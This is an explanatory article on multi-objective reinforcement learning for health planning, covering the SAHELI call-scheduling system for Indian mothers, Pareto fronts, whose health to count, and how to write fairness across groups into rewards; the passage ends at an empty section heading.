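# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for health decisions: trading off outcomes across demographic groups

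## Health decisions as repeated choices with several goals

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions when more than one goal matters. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, or from records of past decisions, which choices raise a single number, such as the score in a game. The multi-objective version keeps a separate number for each goal. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe uses that range from water reservoirs and wind farms to medical treatment. In public health, the decisions might be how strictly to limit contacts during an epidemic, or whom to reach first with a scarce service. The goals might be fewer deaths and lower cost. They might also be the health of different groups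 of people, in which case the program's designers have to address how much one group should give up for another.

### A weekly choice of whom to call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded voice messages about pregnancy and infant care to expectant and new mothers, most of them poor. Roughly 22 per cent drop out within three months. Health workers can phone mothers to encourage them to keep listening, but they can make only a limited number of calls a week for a population of many thousands. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes a trial in which health workers made about 225 calls a week to each of two groups and had reached 20 per cent of the mothers after seven weeks.

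Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, the system that drew up ARMMAN's weekly call list from April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers. SAHELI represents each mother with a separate small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty.

A *state* is what the planner knows about a mother when the week begins. SAHELI has two states, engaging and not engaging, and a mother counts as engaging if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week. The *action* is whether to call her, and the planner can call at most K mothers a week. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each state next week, given her state this week and the action. Each mother therefore has four unknown numbers, which a neural network estimates from registration details such as age, education, income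 and phone ownership. "Markov" refers to the assumption that only the current state and action affect the next state. This is a strong assumption here, because a mother's probabilities are the same whether she stopped listening last week or three months ago.

The *reward* is 1 for each week the mother engages and 0 for each week she does not. A *policy* is a rule that picks the action in every situation, and here it turns the states of all the mothers into a call list. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the long run, usually with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, in which a reward r that arrives after t + 1 steps counts as γᵗ × r today. With γ = 0.9, three weeks of engagement followed by a week without it are worth 1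 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0 = 2.71.

A call doesn't change the current week's reward, but it raises the chance that a mother listens in later weeks. In an invented example, a mother who has stopped listening returns the next week with probability 0.1 without a call and 0.4 with one, while a mother who is listening continues with probability 0.8 without a call and 0.85 with one. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9 and no later calls, the listening state is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.1)) ≈ 2.7 discounted weeks more than the lapsed state. A call to the lapsed mother is then worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 2.7 ≈ 0.73 weeks of listening, and a call to the listening mother only about 0.12. A second lapsed mother shares a phone with her family, so a call raises her chance of returning only from 0.1 to 0.2 and is worth 0.24 weeks. As long as there are enough mothers whose calls are worth 0.73 weeks to fill the list,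 the best policy never calls her.

Finding the exact best list for thousands of mothers would take too much computation, so SAHELI uses a shortcut, the Whittle index. A mother's index is the smallest bonus for not calling her that would make not calling as good as calling, and the K mothers with the highest index get the calls. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, this ranking cut the loss of engagement by 32 per cent compared with no calls. The same number of calls, made in order of enrolment, cut it by 5 per cent, a reduction that could easily be due to chance.

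The reward in this model, however, measures listening rather than health. Verma and colleagues also report telephone interviews held three months after the expected date of delivery, by interviewers who did not know which group each mother had been in. Mothers who had received calls scored higher than comparable mothers without calls on whether they still took calcium tablets (0.31 against 0.24, p = 0.04). The difference for iron tablets (0.28 against 0.23) was not significant at the 5 per cent level. The interviews therefore provide limited evidence that more listening leads to healthier behaviour.

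### From one reward to several

To include health itself in the reward, a planner needs a unit for it. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines length and quality of life. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on treatments, equates one QALY with a year of life in perfect health. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of a patient whose health scores 0.61 on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. Three years in that state equal 1.83 QALYs. A treatment that raises the score to 0.97 and lets her live for five years yields 4.85 QALYs, a gain of 3.02.

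The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures lost health. WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) defines one DALY as a lost year of full health, so a disease's total is the years people lose by dying early plus the healthy years they lose to disability. A good policy raises QALYs or lowers DALYs.

Either unit can serve directly as the reward in a Markov decision process. *From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence*, a paper on cancer care for older patients, describes one whose state combines frailty, the latest test result and the current dose, and whose reward is the QALYs gained in each period. This reward balances the harm of a toxic dose now against later benefit to the same patient. Adding QALYs across a population is harder to justify. POST raises the concern that giving every QALY equal weight can disadvantage patients who start out in worse health.

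A *multi-objective* Markov decision process changes one part of the model. States, actions and transition probabilities stay as they were, but each step now yields a list of rewards, one per objective. If ARMMAN wanted to follow two groups of mothers separately, the reward for a week might be (120, 45), the number of engaging mothers in each. Add these lists up entry by entry, with discounting, average over the possible futures, and the result is the policy's *value vector*. In the notation of Hayes and colleagues, slightly simplified,

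V^π = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where π is the policy, each r is a reward vector and E is the average over possible futures.

Policies can always be ranked by a single reward, allowing for ties, but when rewards are vectors, one policy can do better on one objective and worse on another. We can still call one policy better without deciding which objective matters more if it *dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The value vectors of all the policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*.

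### What an objective can stand for

Nothing in these definitions fixes the meaning of the entries in the vector, and researchers have filled them in quite different ways.

The objectives are often different kinds of outcome. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) trains policies for intensive care on survival and length of stay. For epidemics, *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (Chen and Zilka, 2025) uses new infections, deaths and an economic cost. *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) studies Belgium's exit from its first lockdown, with a new decision each week. It trades off infections or hospital admissions against lost social contacts. Its epidemic model tracks ten age groups separately,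 but the rewards add all ten together. Two policies with equal totals therefore have the same value vector, even if far more of the infections under one of them are among people over 80.

An objective can instead be the health of one group. Weng (2019) observes in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* that most work on multi-objective optimisation has treated the objectives as criteria such as cost or quality, and argues for vectors whose entries are the welfare of the people affected. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a diabetes programme with a few glucose monitors to send out each month. Tech-savvy patients lower their blood sugar quickly once they have a monitor. A less responsive group also benefits but needs the monitors for roughly twice as long, and the remaining patients improve with or without one. The programme gets the largest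 total reduction in blood sugar by sending the monitors to the tech-savvy patients, at the expense of the slower responders. Dividing the monitors equally among everyone would not fix this, because some would go to people who do not need them.

Lastly, an objective can be a measure of fairness. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) adds such measures as extra reward signals alongside the ordinary performance reward. Each equals minus the gap in treatment between two groups or individuals, so the best value is 0. The paper tests this on hiring and fraud detection, but it could easily be applied to a calling programme, where the gap could be the difference between the shares of each group that get a call. Such a measure doesn't measure how well anyone is doing, since two groups in equally bad health can have a gap of 0.

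### Four policies for two groups

Suppose a health service looks after two groups, A and B, with 1,000 members each, and can run one of four policies. Its objectives are the health of A and the health of B. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Healthy years gained per 100 members of A | Healthy years gained per 100 members of B | Healthy years gained in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 2 | 140 |
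| Q | 6 | 6 | 120 |
| R | 3 | 10 | 130 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 100 |

Q dominates S because both groups get 6 under Q and 5 under S, so there is no reason to run S. Neither has a gap between the groups, so both would get the best possible value on a fairness objective that measures only that gap.

No policy dominates P, because no other policy gives A as much as 12, and none dominates R, because no other policy gives B as much as 10. None dominates Q either, because P is worse than Q for B, R is worse for A, and S is worse for both. The Pareto front is therefore (12, 2), (6, 6) and (3, 10), and the planner cannot use dominance to choose among these three policies. A policy on the front can also be unfair, as P is when it gives B very little. As Weng writes, Pareto-optimality itself contains no notion of fairness.

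The last column of the table shows that P produces 20 more healthy years in total than Q. But the totals don't show that moving from Q to P gives A 60 more healthy years and takes 40 away from B. The total of 140 would also be the same if each group gained 7 per 100. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example, in which equal weights rank an outcome of 10 for one user and 0 for the other above 4 for each.

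According to Hayes and colleagues, engineers usually assign points to good and bad events, train the program, and then adjust the points until its behaviour seems acceptable. The people who should be making the trade-off never see the alternatives, and the engineers have to guess what those people want. The trained program is also tied to one set of weights. Bansal and Sharma point out that a program trained with a weight of 0.7 on mortality and 0.3 on length of stay does not suit a hospital that prefers 0.5 and 0.5.

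A reasonable objection to keeping the goals separate is that a health service can run only one policy at a time, so somebody has to rank P, Q and R, and a single number can express that ranking. Hayes and colleagues accept this when the ranking rule is known in advance and unlikely to change. But they doubt that people can usually write the rule down before they have seen the available policies. They add that some rules, including ones that aim at equitable outcomes, do not fit a reward that is added up step by step.

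Whichever side is right about a given case, the planner faces much the same decisions in much the same order. The first is whose health to count, because the value vector leaves out anyone the objectives don't cover. Next, the planner has to write the outcomes, and any measure of fairness, as rewards. The planner can then either combine the objectives before training or let the program learn a set of policies, so that people can compare the figures for P, Q and R and choose among them. Objectives can be combined through weights, minimum guarantees or a welfare function (a rule that turns the outcomes of the groups into one number), but the planner must then also decide whether the result should be fair on average or in each future that might happen. Either way, someone still has to check what the chosen policy does to each group, since a value vector is only a forecast.

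## Deciding whose health is counted

The counted population is everyone whose health enters the objectives. Leaving a group out has a stronger effect than giving it a low weight, because a program in training cannot respond to gains or losses that are not included in any objective. Suppose the health service choosing among P, Q, R and S finds that these policies also affect group C, 1,000 seasonal workers who live in the area but are not registered with the service. The table shows healthy years gained per 100 members and three simple ways of ranking the policies, first without C and then with it.

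| Policy | A | B | C | Sum | Lowest value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 2 | 1 | 14 → 15 | 2 → 1 | 24 → 24 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 1 | 12 → 13 | 6 → 1 | 36 → 36 |
| R | 3 | 10 | 9 | 13 → 22 | 3 → 3 | 30 → 270 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 14 | 10 → 24 | 5 → 5 | 25 → 350 |

When the objectives include only groups A and B, policy P has the highest sum, while policy Q has the highest minimum and the highest product. When group C is included, policy S ranks first on all three measures, but the service had already discarded S because Q dominated it on A and B.

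C can change the result even if it is smaller than the other groups. If the service ranks policies by total healthy years, P ranks first when C has fewer than 125 members, R when it has between 125 and 600, and S when it has more than 600.

Adding a group can bring a dominated policy back onto the Pareto front, as happens here with S, but it cannot remove a policy from the front unless that policy was exactly tied with another on all the earlier objectives. A planner who drops the dominated policies before asking whom the rest affect may therefore discard the policy that would have done most for the missing group.

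### Who tends to be missing

Models often leave out non-residents because the data cover only one country. A model of one country's epidemic can count every infection among residents but none of the infections that residents pass on abroad. Sittimart, Rattanavipapong and colleagues (2024) point out in *An overview of the perspectives used in health economic evaluations* that studies claiming to take the viewpoint of "society" do not always make clear whether they mean one country or the whole world. The distinction matters most when a treatment is scarce or its effects cross borders.

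Carers are more likely to be included. In the 2026 version of its manual, NICE counts health effects on patients and, where relevant, on other people, mainly carers. The evidence has to show that the condition substantially affects carers' quality of life, and how the treatment changes it. *Including carer health related quality of life in NICE health technology* defends the practice by arguing that a health service that aims to get as much health as possible from its budget should also count people whose health changes because a patient's does. In practice, though, if nobody has measured a carer's quality of life, the effect on that carer is counted as zero.

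Some models cannot represent how treating one person affects her contacts. ARMMAN's SAHELI system models each mother separately, so a call to one cannot change the modeled state of another. If a mother passes the advice on to her sister, the model cannot record the effect. This omission may matter little for voice messages, but it would be serious for an infectious disease, where much of the benefit of treating one person goes to people she would otherwise have infected.

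People who never reach a service are harder to notice, because its records don't include them. Kilkari, an Indian programme that makes weekly recorded calls to pregnant women and new mothers, had reached over 10 million subscribers by April 2019. To receive the calls, a woman needs a phone number that a health worker can register. According to *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, 92.8 per cent of Indian households own a mobile phone but only 47.8 per cent of women have access to one. *Cost-effectiveness of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication programme* reports that government registries in the 13 states with Kilkari recorded an average of 21 per cent of pregnancies, so the rest were not eligible.

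Women left out of a mobile health programme also differ from those enrolled in it. Mohan, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Can health information through mobile phones close the divide in health behaviours*, used a 2015 national survey to compare women's access to phones. Access was 55.3 percentage points higher among women with higher education than among women with no schooling, and 47 points higher among the richest women than among the poorest. Inequality continued after enrolment. In a trial in the state of Madhya Pradesh, five call attempts reached 60 per cent of the richest fifth of subscribers but only 40 per cent of the poorest fifth.

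A program trained only on subscribers could get every subscriber to listen without helping anybody else. Its listening rate could even rise because people were removed from the service. Mohan and colleagues warn that the national programme may deactivate numbers it cannot reach, and that marginalised women may be more likely to lose the service this way. If 60 of 100 subscribers listen and the programme removes 20 who don't, the listening rate rises from 60 to 75 per cent although nobody new is listening. Planners can prevent this by fixing the counted population at enrolment and counting anyone who leaves as not listening.

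However, adding women without phones to the objectives would not by itself help them. If phone calls are the only action, their health is the same under every policy, so it does not affect how the policies compare. Counting them makes a difference only if the planner also adds an action that can reach them, such as a home visit.

A simulation also excludes people whose health is affected after it ends. An epidemic planner who stops counting in week 20 can reopen everything in week 19 with almost no increase in counted infections. The same incentive arises in the Belgian COVID-19 study. NICE asks for a time horizon long enough to capture all important differences between treatments, which often means a patient's lifetime. If that extends beyond the trial data, NICE asks analysts to compare several scenarios, including one in which the benefit ends when the treatment does.

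Discounting can have almost the same effect as a cut-off. NICE's standard rate is 3.5 per cent a year, at which a QALY 30 years from now counts as 0.36 of a QALY today. It may consider 1.5 per cent, which gives 0.64, for treatments that restore people to full or nearly full health for a very long time when they would otherwise die or live with very severe impairment. Reinforcement learning can discount future health far more steeply. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, health a year from now counts for about 0.4 per cent of health today. A weekly factor of about 0.9993 would match 3.5 per cent a year.

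Health decisions can also affect people who are not yet born. Today's use of antibiotics, for example, affects which infections doctors will be able to treat decades from now. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that we can affect people who live several generations after us. If he is right, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it does not require us to include them. The philosopher Derek Parfit raises a related problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large policies change who has children with whom and when, so the people who live with the results of a bad policy might never have existed under a better one, and it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. But a planner can count the healthy years that people will live in 2100 without knowing who those people will be. Counted this way, fewer healthy years are a loss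 even if no particular person is worse off.

### Grounds for drawing the line

The usual argument for counting only members' health is that an agency works for its members. NICE reasons this way about costs. It doesn't set the National Health Service's budget, and its task is to recommend an efficient use of that budget and the one for personal social services, so its standard analysis counts only costs to those two budgets. A regional health service could similarly argue that it should count only its members' health, because they pay for it and nobody has authorised it to spend their money on other people.

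This is a fair reason for the service to put members first when it hands out benefits, but a much weaker excuse for harming outsiders. The service may decline to vaccinate a neighbouring region. But if its reopening policy sends infections there, it has made the neighbours worse off, and it can't dismiss their complaint because they don't fund it. Membership might therefore justify giving less weight to outsiders' gains, but it doesn't justify leaving out their losses.

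The all-affected principle in democratic theory would include far more people. It holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, write that many people trace its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately listed its awkward results. Every decision might need a different electorate. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in US elections because US politics affected his country so much.

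In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) argues that borders were once a reasonable stand-in for the people affected. People dealt mostly with their neighbours, and a closed country such as Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival had little effect on outsiders. Borders have become a poor guide to who is affected as states and companies have gained the power to affect people far away. Goodin also insists that the principle concerns only who should have a vote.

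Counting someone's health requires less than giving her a vote. Health services count babies' health even though babies have no vote. Fung and Gray describe a weaker version of the principle, which suits a planner best. It requires decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people's interests, whether or not those people can vote. An entry in the value vector is one way to carry out that review.

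It is still unclear how far the review should reach. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether any interest qualifies or only especially significant ones, and whether a decision must actually, probably or just possibly affect a person. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* limits the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination, which serious illness would surely affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts only Goodin's expansive reading as coherent, which gives a claim to everyone a decision might possibly affect, and concludes that the principle can then no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries.

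The four policies show why a planner still has reason to adopt the expansive reading. C gains 1 under both P and Q, so a service that has narrowed its choice to those two can correctly say that the choice doesn't affect C. The choice does affect C if S is still available, but the service dropped S because it wasn't counting C. A planner can avoid this circularity by asking, before any shortlisting, whom *any* feasible policy would affect.

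For most health services, the list of people to count will be long, though far short of the whole world. The planner can shorten it by ignoring effects too small to change the ranking of policies, but this is safe only for some ways of ranking them. Adding a group C of ten people would not change which policy has the highest total, but it would change which has the best minimum across groups, because the minimum ignores group size.

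### What a perspective does and does not include

In health economics, a study's *perspective* is the viewpoint that determines which costs and outcomes it includes. By Sittimart and colleagues' definitions, a payer perspective covers only the costs to a particular organisation, such as an insurer, and a health-sector perspective adds what patients pay for care out of pocket. A societal perspective also includes travel, lost work and sometimes effects on schools or courts.

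The choice of perspective can change a study's conclusion. Sittimart and colleagues give the example of a Vietnamese programme against dengue that releases mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to spread the virus. The programme costs about $708 per DALY prevented from the provider's perspective and about $420 from the health-sector perspective. From a societal perspective, it saves money as well as improving health. For rotavirus vaccination in the same country, the cost per DALY prevented falls only from $1,777 from a health-system perspective to $1,744 from a societal one.

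Sittimart and colleagues note that the choice of perspective mainly changes which costs a study includes. It does not normally change the health outcomes, such as QALYs or DALYs. A planner who adopts a societal perspective therefore still has to decide whether to count the health of C, even though the term sounds as if it includes everyone.

A narrow perspective can hide costs that the service has shifted to someone else. If a hospital sends patients home earlier, its costs fall, but a daughter may have to give up work to look after her father. The main objection to the societal perspective is that counting lost work favours patients whose recovery produces more earnings, so people of working age can come before pensioners with the same medical need. Sittimart and colleagues contrast the utilitarian case for including these gains with a Kantian argument that health care should be allocated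 by need. They also report a dispute over double counting, since a QALY may already include part of the value of being able to work.

Sittimart and colleagues find a provider perspective easier to justify in the United Kingdom, where the aim is to get the most health from a fixed health budget, than in countries where patients pay much of the cost themselves. Some guidelines, including India's, recommend a *disaggregated* societal perspective, which lists costs and outcomes separately by sector or by who bears them. This suits multi-objective learning well, because each item on the list can become an entry in the value vector. The service can then keep residents, carers and outsiders as separate entries and debate their weights later. Each extra entry makes the set of undominated policies larger and harder to compare, but leaving an entry out gives it a weight of zero without any debate.

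### Dividing the counted population into groups

The way a planner divides people into groups can change the answer even if the population stays the same. Suppose there are again only A and B, but B is split into two halves of 500. Q gives 10 healthy years per 100 members to one half and 2 to the other, while P, R and S give both halves the same amount. B's average under Q is still 6, but the lowest value for any group under Q is now 2, so S has the best minimum because it gives everyone 5. S also returns to the Pareto front, since Q is no longer better than S for every group.

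Splitting B does not change the total number of healthy years, but it does change an unweighted sum of the group rates. Adding the three rates per 100 gives P a score of 12 + 2 + 2 = 16 and R a score of 3 + 10 + 10 = 23, so R overtakes P only because B now appears twice. Weighting each half by its share of B restores the old scores of 14 for P and 13 for R.

Averages from real data can hide the same kind of split. *Alignment of Air Pollution Exposure Inequality Metrics with Environmental Justice* (Chambliss, La Frinere-Sandoval et al., 2024) criticises studies of air pollution in the United States that summarise each racial or ethnic group by its average exposure. Doing so treats a group's members as interchangeable, although they differ in income, culture and where they live. Researchers can also report each group's 90th percentile, or compare neighbourhoods, but they then have to decide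 whether a gap between averages matters more than a gap between the most exposed members.

Finer detail doesn't always reduce total health. In Detroit, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its traditional approach to air quality with one that used local data on pollution, population and health. *Maximizing health benefits and minimizing inequality* (2011) reports that the local approach roughly doubled the health benefits while costing less than 20 per cent more, and that it left less inequality in the risks of death and asthma hospitalisation from fine particles. Much of the gain may have come from better targeting in general, so the case study does not isolate the effect of looking at subgroups.

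A planner who compares men with women, and then rich with poor, can miss a policy that fails poor women in particular. But there are 2ᵈ such intersections for d ways of grouping people, as Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) note in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 intersections and twenty give more than a million, so a method that keeps a separate objective for each one would soon become unworkable.

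In their model, each state belongs to one or more groups, and the reward earned there goes to all of them. The value of policy π for group g is

V^g(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) × g(sₜ) ]

where g(s) is 1 if state s belongs to the group and 0 if it does not. The aim is to make the lowest of these values as high as possible, or to guarantee each group at least some level α and then maximise the total.

Eaton and colleagues treat this as a game between two algorithms. The *learner* finds a good policy for a single reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The *regulator* then finds the group furthest below its guarantee and raises the weight on that group's reward, and the learner trains again. After many rounds, the method produces a random mixture of the policies the learner found.

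The method saves time because the regulator searches for the worst-off group by optimisation instead of checking each group. When the model is small enough to list every state, the time needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is proportional to d rather than 2ᵈ. A similar result holds for larger models if membership depends on combinations of yes-or-no characteristics. Both results assume that the learner and the regulator can each solve their own part of the problem.

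The experiment used an artificial network rather than health data. A program moved around the network collecting rewards, and the groups were sets of points with different numbers of connections. Without a guaranteed minimum reward for each group, the best policy was to go to a well-connected point and stay there, for a reward of up to 0.3 per step. With a guaranteed minimum of 0.04, all groups reached that level after a few rounds. Higher minimums brought the groups' rewards closer together but lowered the total. The test used a simpler version of the algorithm that lacks the full version's guarantee of speed.

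A health planner would need to adjust the method for group size before using it, because V^g is a group's *total* reward, which is low for small groups simply because they have fewer people. A group of 50 people that gains 10 healthy years per 100 people has a total of 5, while a group of 1,000 that gains 2 per 100 has a total of 20. An algorithm that raises the lowest total would help the group of 50, whose members already gain more per person. With thousands of intersecting groups, the one with the lowest total would often be one of the smallest. Dividing each group's reward by its size would solve this, as would setting a different guarantee for each group, which Eaton and colleagues allow.

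Faster algorithms don't solve the shortage of data. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out that many intersections contain very few people. In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) had ARMMAN data on 7,668 mothers, with eight categories of income, seven of education, five of language and three of phone ownership. Those four characteristics alone make 840 combinations, with an average of about nine mothers in each. In a group of nine, one more listener raises the listening rate by 11 percentage points. A planner who wants reliable figures has to merge groups, and merging can hide the kind of split that made Q look fair.

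### Characteristics missing from the records

Some groups don't appear in the data because the service chose not to record them. Wang and colleagues report that ARMMAN doesn't collect caste or religion, which they describe as constitutionally protected and particularly sensitive. After consulting public health and field experts, they used education and income as signs of disadvantage when testing for fairness.

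ARMMAN has a risk score built from similar information. According to *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024), a mother gets one point if her schooling stopped before the tenth year, one if her household's income is at most 10,000 rupees and one if she doesn't own her phone. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) reports that ARMMAN has found that the score correlates highly with eventual health outcomes. The score may therefore be a good way to find mothers at risk, but it cannot show whether two mothers with the same score and different castes do equally well.

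There is reason to think caste matters here. The national survey that Mohan and colleagues used does record caste, and women's access to phones was 27.1 percentage points lower among the scheduled tribes than in the general caste category. Part of that gap presumably reflects income and schooling. ARMMAN's data cannot show how much of it remains between mothers of equal income and schooling.

The fairness test was also fairly weak. In simulation, Wang and colleagues compared the mothers selected for calls by their new training method with those selected by an older one. Average income was 11,190 rupees under the new method and 10,560 under the old, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), and 94 per cent of the mothers selected by each method were below the international poverty line. They took this to suggest that the new method is not biased by income. But the results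 would look the same if both methods neglected the poorest mothers equally. A better test would compare the selected mothers with everyone enrolled, and their later listening with that of mothers in similar need.

*Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) studied a system for scheduling Kilkari's calls without any demographic data on subscribers. The paper suggests that the system could reduce inequality, because the study by Mohan and colleagues found that marginalised women need more call attempts. That is plausible, but nobody can check the effect on each group without demographic data.

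The law limits what planners can do about such gaps. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain public-health purposes. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. India's constitution forbids the state from discriminating on grounds including caste and religion, but lets it make special provision for disadvantaged castes and tribes.

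Whether to record a characteristic and whether to act on it are separate questions. A service might keep ethnicity in a protected file, use it only to check results, and leave it out of the state from which the policy chooses its actions. If ethnic groups have separate objectives, training requires each person's group to calculate the rewards, but the finished policy can run without it. The planner will need legal advice on whether training a policy this way amounts to using ethnicity to decide who gets care.

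### Whether some people's health should count for more

Deciding whose health is counted leaves open how much weight each person's health should get. NICE gives an extra QALY the same weight whoever receives it, except in specific circumstances. The main arguments for unequal weights are based on how much healthy life a person has had, how ill she is now, and whether her group has suffered past injustice.

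The health economist Alan Williams developed the *fair innings* argument in a 1997 paper in *Health Economics*. He argued that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, and that people who will fall short of it have a stronger claim than people who have already passed it. Because the argument is based on health over a whole lifetime, it supports giving priority to poorer people, who can expect fewer healthy years, as well as to the young.

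The philosopher John Harris had put the opposing case in *The Value of Life* (1985). He argued that anyone who wants to go on living loses the rest of her life if she dies, and that each of us can value the rest of our life equally, whatever our age. On this view, an older patient who wants to live is wronged if her age counts against her. Harris nevertheless saw the appeal of fair innings, since an early death seems tragic in a way that a death in old age doesn't. One reply to the charge of ageism is that everybody passes through every age, so a rule that favours the young, unlike one that favours an ethnic group, can treat people equally over their whole lives.

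Because women live longer than men on average, fair innings also seems to give men priority, which many of its supporters may not want. Aki Tsuchiya and Williams asked in a 2005 paper whether men were being treated inequitably. A planner who finds this priority unacceptable needs a reason to give weight to shorter lives caused by poverty but not to those caused by being male.

Priority by severity depends on a patient's illness and prospects. It is often based on Parfit's priority view, from his lecture *Equality or Priority?*, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The usual objection is that treatment sometimes helps the sickest patients least. If severity is given enough weight, a health service may spend heavily on very small gains while other patients go without large ones.

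How the service measures severity also matters. *Absolute shortfall*, used in Norway, is the number of future QALYs that a patient loses to the disease. *Proportional shortfall*, used in the Netherlands, is the share of remaining QALYs that the patient loses. In an invented example, an 80-year-old woman has had 70 QALYs and would expect 6 more in normal health, but only 0.5 with her disease. A 30-year-old man has had 25 and would expect 40 more in normal health, or 30 with his disease. He has priority under absolute shortfall, because he loses 10 QALYs and she loses 5.5, but she has priority under proportional shortfall, because she loses 92 per cent of her remaining QALYs and he loses 25 per cent of his. Fair innings also gives him priority, because without treatment he will have had 55 QALYs over his life and she will have had 70.5.

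The argument from past disadvantage applies to groups. Chambliss and colleagues describe a "socially weighted" approach to air pollution, which gives priority to people whose health is more vulnerable because of structural racism. One possible reason for this priority is that the same pollution harms these people more. A planner who measures health correctly has already included that harm, so an extra weight would count it twice. Another possible reason is that society owes them redress for the injustice itself, which does call for extra weight. But group membership is only a rough guide to who has suffered. A wealthy member of a disadvantaged group would gain priority over a poor person outside it, which is why Chambliss and colleagues recommend combining several characteristics, such as race and income.

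The table for P, Q, R and S shows only what each group gains, so none of these arguments can be applied to it yet. Suppose members of A can expect 70 healthy years over their lives and members of B only 60. A planner who wants to raise the smallest gain would choose Q, which gives each group 6 per 100, while one who wants to raise the shortest healthy lifetime would choose R, which gives B the most.

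## Writing health outcomes and fairness as rewards

A planner who wants to raise the shortest healthy lifetime, rather than the smallest gain, has to write that aim into the rewards. The reward vector can hold one reward for each kind of outcome, one for each group, or a separate reward for fairness.

### Three designs for the same four policies

The table shows the four policies under each design. The only outcome here is healthy years, and the fairness reward is the negative of the gap between the two groups' gains per 100 members.

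| Policy | One reward per outcome (total healthy years) | One reward per group (gains per 100 in A and B) | Total and a fairness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 140 | (12, 2) | (140, −10) |
| Q | 120 | (6, 6) | (120, 0) |
| R | 130 | (3, 10) | (130, −7) |
| S | 100 | (5, 5) | (100, 0) |

Outcome rewards measure how much health a policy produces and, if the planner adds objectives for cost or lost social contact, what people give up for it. Each outcome needs only one objective. But each reward is a sum over the whole population, so it doesn't show how outcomes differ between groups. Suppose one epidemic policy leads to 100 deaths, spread evenly over five income groups, and another costs the same and leads to 99 deaths, 90 of them in the poorest group. On total deaths and cost, the second policy dominates the first. Changing the weights on deaths and cost cannot reverse this, because the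 totals contain no information about income. The rewards that Reymond and colleagues use for Belgium leave out differences between age groups in the same way.

Separate rewards for each group show who benefits. They often need no new measurements. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in many applications the single training reward is already built from components, which can belong to different stakeholders or user groups. But group rewards don't show the kind of benefit. If each is measured in QALYs, saving a few lives can look the same as relieving mild pain in many people. A planner who wants to see both who benefits and how needs one objective for each outcome in each group, so three outcomes and ten age groups make 30 objectives. With that many objectives, few policies will dominate any other, so the Pareto front will exclude few of them.

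A fairness reward can summarise any number of groups. *Learning Fair Policies for Infectious Diseases Mitigation using Path Integral Control* (Jia, Park and colleagues, 2025) builds several measures of unfairness into vaccination and lockdown policies for a population divided into groups. Using one reward for each pair of groups would require 45 rewards for ten groups. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which designs a reward for handling complaints to New York City, avoids this by using only the largest gap between any two groups. However, the gap does not show which group is better off. A policy that gave A 2 and B 12 would have the same entries as P, (140, −10), so a planner who thinks B has been neglected could not tell the two policies apart.

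Giving each group its own health reward is the best default when there are only a few groups. A planner who knows the group sizes can use these rewards to calculate both the total health outcome and the gap between groups, but cannot recover each group's outcome from the total and the gap. A separate fairness reward is more useful when there are many groups, or when the concern is something that health outcomes don't show, such as who was offered treatment.

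### Equal treatment and equal results

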